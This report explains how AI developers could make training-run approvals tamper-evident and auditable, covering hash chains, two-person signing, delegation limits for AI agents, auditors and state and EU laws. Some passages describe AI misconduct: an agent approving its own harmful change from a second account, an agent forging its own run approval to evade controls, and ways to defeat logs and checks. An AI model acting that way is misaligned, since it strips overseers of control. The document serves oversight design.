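If the committee had signed approval 1240 this way, changing 1.2 million to 3.6 million would have changed the hash, and the signatures would no longer have matched. The run would have stopped at 09:00 on 11 June unless the committee had signed an extension.

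A long run consists of many jobs, and all but the first start from checkpoints that did not exist when the committee signed. The approval therefore has to cover both the original checkpoint and any saved under that approval. The check would fail if a job tried to load a checkpoint from a different approval. So the team that split its run into approvals A to D would have to name job 4's checkpoint in request B, and software could then add the compute already used to produce it.

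Engineers also fix bugs in the middle of a run. If the approval covered only one exact version of the code, a small overnight correction could leave 5,000 chips idle until the committee approved it. A more practical rule would allow any code that a second engineer has reviewed and require the hash of each version to be logged. Hashing the data is less of an obstacle. At 1 gigabyte per second, one processor core would take almost five hours to hash the 17 terabytes in the earlier example, but 100 cores working on separate files could finish in about three minutes.

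Companies already have systems that could perform this check. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes Kubernetes admission policies that control the privileges and network access of research workloads. A similar policy could require a valid approval before a workload starts.

An administrator with full control could still switch the check off, add a false key to the list of signers, or start a program directly on the machines. The company can require a second person to approve the first two actions. For the third, it can refuse to release datasets and checkpoints to any program without credentials from the scheduler. Petrie and colleagues would put the check inside their proposed tamper-proof chip enclosure, so that the chip would not run a computation above a set size without an unexpired licence.

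### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i),

where r_i is record i, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0.

A toy function shows the effect. Let H(h, r) be the remainder when 17h + r is divided by 997, and let h_0 = 1. The three records give approved amounts in thousands of GPU-hours, and someone later changes the second from 1,200 to 3,600.

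| Record | Original value | Original hash | Value after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 | 500 | 517 | 500 | 517 |
| r_2 | 1,200 | 19 | 3,600 | 425 |
| r_3 | 800 | 126 | 800 | 49 |

If the editor changes the second record but not its hash, recomputing the hash gives 425 instead of the stored 19. If the editor also replaces 19 with 425, the third record's hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the editor has to replace every hash from the second record to the end of the log.

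An easier way with the toy function is to change the third record from 800 to 877, which brings the last hash back to 126. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement record that gives the same hash.

But anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later hashes in moments, and the new chain will be consistent. The change is detectable only if someone the editor doesn't control has kept the original last hash, 126. An outside auditor could hold it, or the company could publish it. If the company sends out the latest hash every night, the editor has at most a day to alter a record without being detected. A hash sent out on the night of 29 May would expose the 10 June edit to approval 1240.

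### Merkle trees and outside copies

A hash chain is slow to check when an auditor wants to verify one record among millions, because the auditor has to recompute every hash that comes after it. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs instead. For four records, the top hash, or root, is

H(H(H(r_1), H(r_2)), H(H(r_3), H(r_4))).

To prove that r_2 is in the log, the company supplies r_2, H(r_1), and the combined hash of r_3 and r_4. The auditors calculate the root from these and compare it with the copy they already hold. With a million records, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order.

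The auditor can hold the root without seeing the company's research plans. The company should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who obtained one record's hash could guess the record's likely contents, such as a project name and 900,000 GPU-hours, and check each guess against the hash.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity, has used Merkle trees on a very large scale for more than a decade. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that come without evidence of logging, and a site's owner can watch the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested. The system makes false certificates hard to use secretly, though it does not prevent them. An AI developer could copy this monitoring by notifying the committee's chair of every new approval in her name. She would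 then learn of a forgery the same day, rather than months later if an auditor happened to select it.

One outside copy may not be enough, because a developer could keep two versions of its log and show one to the board and the other to the auditor. Trusted Shops, a company that certifies online shops, acknowledges this weakness in the documentation for its own protocol. Its signatures show that a response came from Trusted Shops and was not altered, but Trusted Shops could still give different users contradictory answers. It plans to add a public log. If a developer's board and auditor each receive the latest root of its log, they can compare the two roots directly.

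### Connecting a model to its approval

Software developers also sign statements about how they produced a file. In-toto is a framework for such statements. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which includes key ideas from Google's check, grades how hard the build records are to fake. The Python Package Index publishes in-toto statements for many packages, including the package that accompanies *TRACE v0.1*, a 2026 specification for records about AI agents. That package's statement links the package's hash to its source repository, the exact code version and the automated process that published it. It also gives an entry number in the public log of Sigstore, a project for signing software.

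A signed statement for each checkpoint could link its hash to the code, data, starting checkpoint and approval number. The scheduler or another service should sign it, since a researcher who wrote the statement could enter any approval number. The company could then refuse to release or further train a model without a complete set of statements. This rule would also stop a team from using a model it had trained on outside chips and copied back.

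### Two-person approval at AI developers

AI developers publish some rules on two-person approval, but mostly for access to model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described a system in which an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. In a 2024 article, OpenAI described multi-party approval for access to weights and for merging code into the branch from which it deploys infrastructure. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights.

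None of these rules covers permission to start a training run. A rule on weights may involve a second person in a run that starts from a protected checkpoint, but a run that starts from scratch needs no existing weights.

Both companies have, however, held back training until it passed a check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes for about a month to its production reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises for rewards. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, and each one they fixed needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many of the company's workloads stayed paused in August until they met new security requirements. Blocking work at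 the start is therefore feasible at large developers, although these checks concerned safety and security, not whether an approval was genuine.

A two-person rule works only if different people control the two approving accounts. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the risk report of the same name covers an incident in which an AI agent attacked an open-source project by submitting a harmful change and approving it from a second account it controlled. A committee could make such self-approval harder by issuing each member's signing key in person.

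The number of signatures matters too. If each of five committee members' keys has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker has enough keys is:

- 41 per cent if any one member can approve a run.
- 8 per cent if any two can.
- 0.9 per cent if it takes three.

Requiring all five members to approve would be safer still, but one on holiday could then hold up every run. The chances are higher if the members all report to the same director.

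### Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both carry it out and hide it. For the invented developer, the division might look like this:

| Duty | Who has it | What they can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Request and run the training | Research team | Sign as an approver |
| Approve the run | Safety committee | Submit the job |
| Operate the scheduler | Cluster staff | Switch off the check |
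| Keep the list of signers' keys | Security team | Add a key |
| Hold the latest hash | Outside auditor | Change the log |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility for safeguards similarly. A group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A director with power over several of these groups could still override this division of responsibility.

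### Emergency approvals

Google's engineers can override the check in an emergency, such as an outage, but they must give a justification. The system logs the justification with a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. A separate process checks running jobs at least once a day and reports any that don't meet the current policy.

Training runs should need emergency approval less often than broken services do. A crash at night isn't an emergency if the original approval covers restarts, and a delayed run normally costs money but doesn't interrupt anyone's service. Otherwise, the invented developer could let one committee member sign an emergency approval within the limits suggested for spoken approvals (100,000 GPU-hours and 24 hours). A different member would review it the next working day.

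If the reviewer rejects the run, the compute has already been used, but the scheduler should block other jobs from loading the checkpoint. Otherwise, a team could use emergency approvals to train a model in stages and accept a reprimand for each one.

Exceptions also accumulate. Anthropic's 2025 report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. An exception for a training run should therefore have an end date, so someone has to justify renewing it.

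### When an AI agent requests or launches a job

An AI agent gets all of its authority to use a company's chips from a person, who can't delegate more authority than they have. If Ortiz holds an approval for 900,000 GPU-hours, she might let a coding agent use 50,000 of them for three days. If the agent starts five more agents, all six must share the 50,000.

*TrustChain Trust* (2026) describes signed delegation of this kind. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. It includes limits on what an agent may do, how long its permission lasts and how many times agents can pass it on, and it covers dividing budgets and withdrawing permission. For a training job, the scheduler would trace the delegations back to the original approval and count the job's GPU-hours against it.

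The agent needs its own key so that the log shows which jobs are its own and which are Ortiz's. Each entry should contain the agent's identity, the model and version behind it, the person or agent that delegated the task, the limits, and the approval number. A hash of the agent's instructions would let an auditor confirm later that nobody had rewritten them. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also includes least privilege and traceable identity among its principles for managing agents. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another Internet-Draft, would let an agent prove its identity with an entry in a transparency log.

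AI agents should not count as approvers, because a requester who controls two agents could use one to approve the other's request. Requiring a person to touch a hardware key helps, but an agent that controls the person's laptop could display one request and have the key sign another. The key or a separate device should therefore show the project and GPU-hours before the person signs.

AI models already help with related decisions. OpenAI reported in a 2024 article that GPT-4 suggested which access permissions an employee should request, and people checked the suggestions. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes. A model could usefully check a training-run request for missing compute or a suspicious starting checkpoint, as long as people still provide the required signatures.

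TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) aims to produce reliable records of what AI agents do. The security company OPAQUE leads the project, whose founding collaborators include AMD, Intel and Microsoft, and the Linux Foundation will govern it. A processor with the right security features measures the software it has loaded, and TRACE puts that measurement into a signed record. An administrator who edited the record would invalidate the signature.

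The example record in *TRACE v0.1* lists a payments agent, its model, a hash of the model's weights, the policy in force and a hash of the agent's three tool calls. It has no field for a human approver or for the person who delegated the task. An AI developer could add these fields. Without them, the record can show that an agent ran under a certain policy, but not that anyone had authority to start it.

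TRACE is still a vendor's proposal, and version 0.1 is a developer preview that may change in ways that break existing software. OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential-computing products, says the TRACE software had 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use it.

### What valid signatures leave open

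A valid signature shows that someone used the approver's key to sign that exact request, but the request itself may be false. A team could describe a flagship model's training run as a "stability test" and get three valid signatures. Similarly, a hash of the dataset proves that nobody swapped the data after the approval, but not that the data matches its description.

People who sign an approval may not have understood the request, or even read it. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long. Signatures would have authenticated those decisions without correcting them. A developer could ask each approver to write down the run's total compute, including the compute used to train the starting checkpoint, before signing. This would at least expose anyone who had not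 read the request.

Cryptography cannot rule out collusion. If three of the five committee members agree to hide a run's purpose, their signatures will still be valid. Adding a randomly chosen reviewer from another department would make such an agreement riskier. The log proves only that nobody changed or removed its records. If nobody recorded a run, or the run used chips outside the system, there is no hash to compare.

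### The cost in delay

Cryptographic approvals cause delay mainly because people take time to sign them. A computer can check a signature in under a thousandth of a second. If 5,000 chips at $2 an hour each wait four hours for signatures, the company loses $40,000, or about 0.6 per cent of the $7.2 million that 3.6 million GPU-hours would cost. It loses less if the scheduler fills the gap with other jobs.

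Small runs are a bigger problem because there are so many of them to approve. If two people each spent ten minutes on every one of the invented developer's 2,000 monthly approvals, signing would take 667 hours a month, roughly the work of four full-time employees. If only approvals above 100,000 GPU-hours needed two signatures, there could be at most 720 of them a month, since together they can't exceed 72 million GPU-hours, and signing them would take no more than 240 hours. The approvers would also have more reason to read each request, because fewer would be routine.

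Published evidence on delay is thin and comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in 2025 that its stricter reviews of code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covered. Those standards involved rebuilding research environments and watching models as they ran, which is much more work than checking a signature, so signed approvals would probably cost less and cause less delay.

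A company could measure how much delay a check would cause before enforcing it. Google Cloud sells a version of Google's check that can either block software that breaks a policy or let it run and log the violation. The hypothetical developer could use the logging mode for a month, count the honest jobs the check would have stopped, and fix the rules that would have stopped most of them before turning on blocking.

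## Independent checks and legal duties

Signed approvals and tamper-evident logs can't expose a run if the people who control them agree to hide it. Someone outside that group has to examine the records, and needs a reason to ask about approvals. AI developers publish little about who has access to these records, so the table describes what each body normally does at a large company.

| Body | What it can usually see | To whom it reports | Would it meet a run approval in its ordinary work? |
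|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Any company record, if the board grants that right | The board's audit committee | Only if its yearly plan includes run approvals |
| Board of directors | What executives present, and anything else it demands | Shareholders | Perhaps, for a flagship run |
| Financial auditor | Contracts, invoices and controls over spending | The audit committee and shareholders | Seldom; it sees the purchase of chips more than their use |
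| Safety evaluator | The model, and sometimes staff and internal records | The company, and often the public | Rarely; it usually receives a model after training |
| Regulator | Published policies, confidential summaries, incident reports | The government | No, unless it opens an investigation |

Internal audit is probably best placed to detect falsified approvals, because it works inside the company all year and can report concerns above the level of research managers. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that an internal audit team could give directors a more accurate picture of risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. But internal auditors are still employees, and a chief executive who controls their budget or careers can discourage them from asking awkward questions.

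A board can order an audit of run approvals even if executives object. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The co-founders, however, hold 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote. Directors would still need a reason to order an audit, as Helen Toner had when she requested the safety documents for GPT-4.

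Some models never leave the company that trained them, so customers and outside testers would not notice that they exist. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers set up a board and a technical team to supervise internal use of advanced models. Staff would get different levels of access according to need, and the company would describe each model to cleared employees and government agencies before internal use began.

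These bodies would supervise the use of a model, not the decision to train it. They could still help expose false approvals by refusing to let anyone use a model until its run lineage had been traced back to genuine approvals. A team that trained a model secretly would then have trouble using it openly.

### What the laws would punish

Whether a falsified approval breaks the law usually depends on the developer's own rules. In the table, "framework" means the document in which a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk.

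| Law | Is a falsified run approval itself a breach? | What else could be a breach | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if following the framework required a genuine approval | A false statement about risk or about following the framework | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
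| EU AI Act | No | A late notice, or misleading information given to the European Commission | The Commission can request documents and evaluate models |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. The topics include internal governance and the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but not the decision to start training.

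If the invented developer's framework says that a safety committee approves every large run, starting a run on a forged approval breaks the framework. That violates SB 53 even if nobody makes a public statement about it. If the framework doesn't mention run approvals, the forgery probably isn't a violation, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave run approvals out.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If the chief executive announces that the company has followed its framework, without knowing that someone altered approval 1240, the statement is false, but the exemption might cover it. A court could ask whether it was reasonable to make the claim without checking any approvals. The exemption doesn't apply to the separate duty to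 follow the framework.

California's law may not apply to the invented team's run, because the run is far below its threshold. The resulting model counts as a frontier model only if the team started from a much larger one.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a company's risk staff don't know that a model exists, they can't assess it, so an accurate summary of their assessments can still omit it. The summaries are confidential. One science adviser reviews them, and the office can't order a company to change anything, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

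Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the company pays any penalty, not the person who forged the approval. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million late in the bill's passage, according to a California Legislature analysis. At $2 per GPU-hour, the invented developer would lose about $1 million by leaving the team's 5,000 chips idle for four days.

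The whistleblower rules may do more to expose false approvals than the fines do to deter them. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The law allows developers to withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it, but doesn't require them to. A company would therefore need its own rule to keep a report about a false approval from the person who claimed the approval.

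SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft of the bill also covered contractors. A cluster administrator who notices a large job without an approval ticket may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but if the developer's safety framework doesn't require approval for the job, there may be no violation to report.

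If an AI agent forged its own approval, SB 53 could require the developer to report it within 15 days. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A human forging the same approval would not trigger this duty.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the rule on false statements and its exemption. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower section of its own.

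New York's regulator may demand more of developers than California's. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and false information in it can bring a further penalty. The act requires the statement to include only owners, addresses and contacts, but the office can require more, such as a description of the controls on training runs.

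Illinois's AI safety law is the first in any state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the official summary in *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026).

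According to the law firm Akerman, the Illinois auditor will test whether a developer follows its stated protocols. Transformer notes that the auditor won't test whether those protocols are any good. The auditor therefore has reason to sample approvals if a framework requires committee approval for large runs, but could otherwise complete the audit without seeing one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois otherwise closely tracks the other two states' laws, but with stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. California also considered a yearly audit. A State Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't require any.

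*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that in the EU, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP face safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. A genuine approval for a run above 10^25 FLOP arguably starts the two-week period. If a team splits the run across several approvals, the legal department may not realise that a notice is due.

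The act doesn't regulate internal approvals, so a forged one becomes a legal problem only through its effects, such as a late notice or a misleading answer to the Commission. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in the American states. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $900 million.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management works, and the code gives a head of internal audit as an example. Of these laws and codes, it comes closest to the internal audit that Schuett recommends, though it doesn't specify that the auditor should examine run approvals.

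### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, The Tech Portal reports. Financial auditors will examine whether Anthropic records these costs in the right period and category and discloses its commitments properly, but they have no general duty to check whether a safety committee approved the workloads run on that compute.

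If the invented developer records a month of training as customer service, its accounts will overstate the cost of serving customers and understate research spending by $7.2 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. Financial auditors concentrate on errors large enough to influence investors, and one common rule of thumb puts that threshold at 0.5 per cent of revenue. On Anthropic's revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, the threshold is about $166 million, or 83 million GPU-hours at the same price.

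At 40 per cent utilisation, 83 million H100-hours amount to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A run could therefore cross even California's threshold while costing too little to matter to a financial auditor on size alone. A smaller misstatement can still matter if a senior manager made it deliberately, but the auditor would first have to notice it.

Controls over financial reporting may help indirectly. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives at listed companies certify their financial reports, management assesses the controls behind them, and at larger companies an outside auditor tests those controls. If the invented developer used one ticket system for both purchases and training runs, the auditor would test who can edit the system's records and might find that Ortiz could change an approved amount. A newly listed company can normally wait until its second annual report for the assessment and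 the outside test, which for Anthropic would mean early 2028.

US securities law also prohibits knowingly falsifying a listed company's books and records, and requires accounting controls that allow access to assets only as management has authorised. A forged approval for a training run might not violate these rules, even though chips are assets. In July 2024, a federal judge in the case against the software company SolarWinds held that the provision on controls covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity. A court might likewise decide that it doesn't cover safety approvals. A forged purchase order for 5,000 chips would be a much clearer violation.

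### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 several developers promised to admit more outside reviewers. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (CNBC, 2026). A company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who never examines a run approval.

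Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work alongside staff, so they could in principle compare approvals with the scheduler's records during a run, if their contracts allow it. In October, CNBC reported that the companies had not settled who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

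Anthropic has chosen staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic was also discussing a trial of some "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and other groups that would use their own money. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was still finalising contracts. None of these announcements mentions access to compute-allocation or run-approval records.

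Evaluators also have few staff compared with the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. An evaluator that depends on one developer for income may hesitate to publish an unfavourable finding. California's governor recently signed two bills that could help, CNBC reports, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors.

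### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

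Balesni, who earlier helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors*, says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He denies leaking intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

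OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what their letter described and that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

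The dispute matters for approvals because an evaluator has to ask someone inside the company whether a run was approved. If employees fear dismissal for answering, the evaluator may get only what management chooses to provide. SB 53 might not protect employees who answer, because it covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues but does not list outside evaluators.

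A developer has to protect its secrets, so an evaluator's visit can't entitle every employee to share everything. The company could give evaluators and employees a written list of the records that evaluators may see and the staff who may discuss them. Employees would then know what they could say, and a later dispute would not depend on a spoken permission.

### Limits on research compute

False approvals would become more valuable if governments limited the compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable. AI Futures Project tentatively suggests, as one option, requiring US companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities research.

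For the invented developer, 5 per cent is 3.6 million GPU-hours a month, exactly the size of the team's run. If the company now uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities, as in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, a hidden run of that size increases its capabilities compute by about 8 per cent. Under the 5 per cent limit, the same run would double its capabilities compute. The accounts would also have to be more accurate, because an error of 2 per cent of total capacity, which seemed tolerable when the auditor was looking for this run, would equal 40 per cent of the compute the company could legally use for capabilities.

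AI Futures Project's partial remedy for false labels is to require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A team that disguised capabilities work as safety research would then reveal its discoveries to competitors. The team could avoid this by recording the training as customer service instead. Auditors inside the company would check for such mislabeling, though AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh.

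Another option would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would give companies a reason to lie about when training ended. A company could backdate a checkpoint, or describe several more weeks of training as a minor update. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objects that the end of training would be hard to define.

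The case for compute limits is that they would give researchers and governments more time to manage the risks as AI systems take over more of AI research, while companies could still earn money from existing models. Compute is also easier to measure than risk, and a government would find it harder to use a limit against a company it dislikes if the same limit applies to every company.

AI Futures Project concedes that a fixed percentage would produce much of its delay while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less. Engineers would also keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. In theory, the group prefers a limit on each company's estimated risk, but it thinks this would take longer to prepare and be easier to abuse.

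In the blog's comments, one reader argues that no existing US statute mentions compute allocation and that a new one could take four to six years to become an enforceable rule. Another replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A third worries that limits would let China take the lead in AI. AI Futures Project had already argued that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they learn from American models and sometimes steal from American developers.

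Another commenter doubts that auditors would keep their access once it mattered. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, so it could narrow that access when a finding might stop a training run. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry that banks can't withdraw. Auditors enforcing a compute limit would probably need a similar right, including access to approval tickets and scheduler records.
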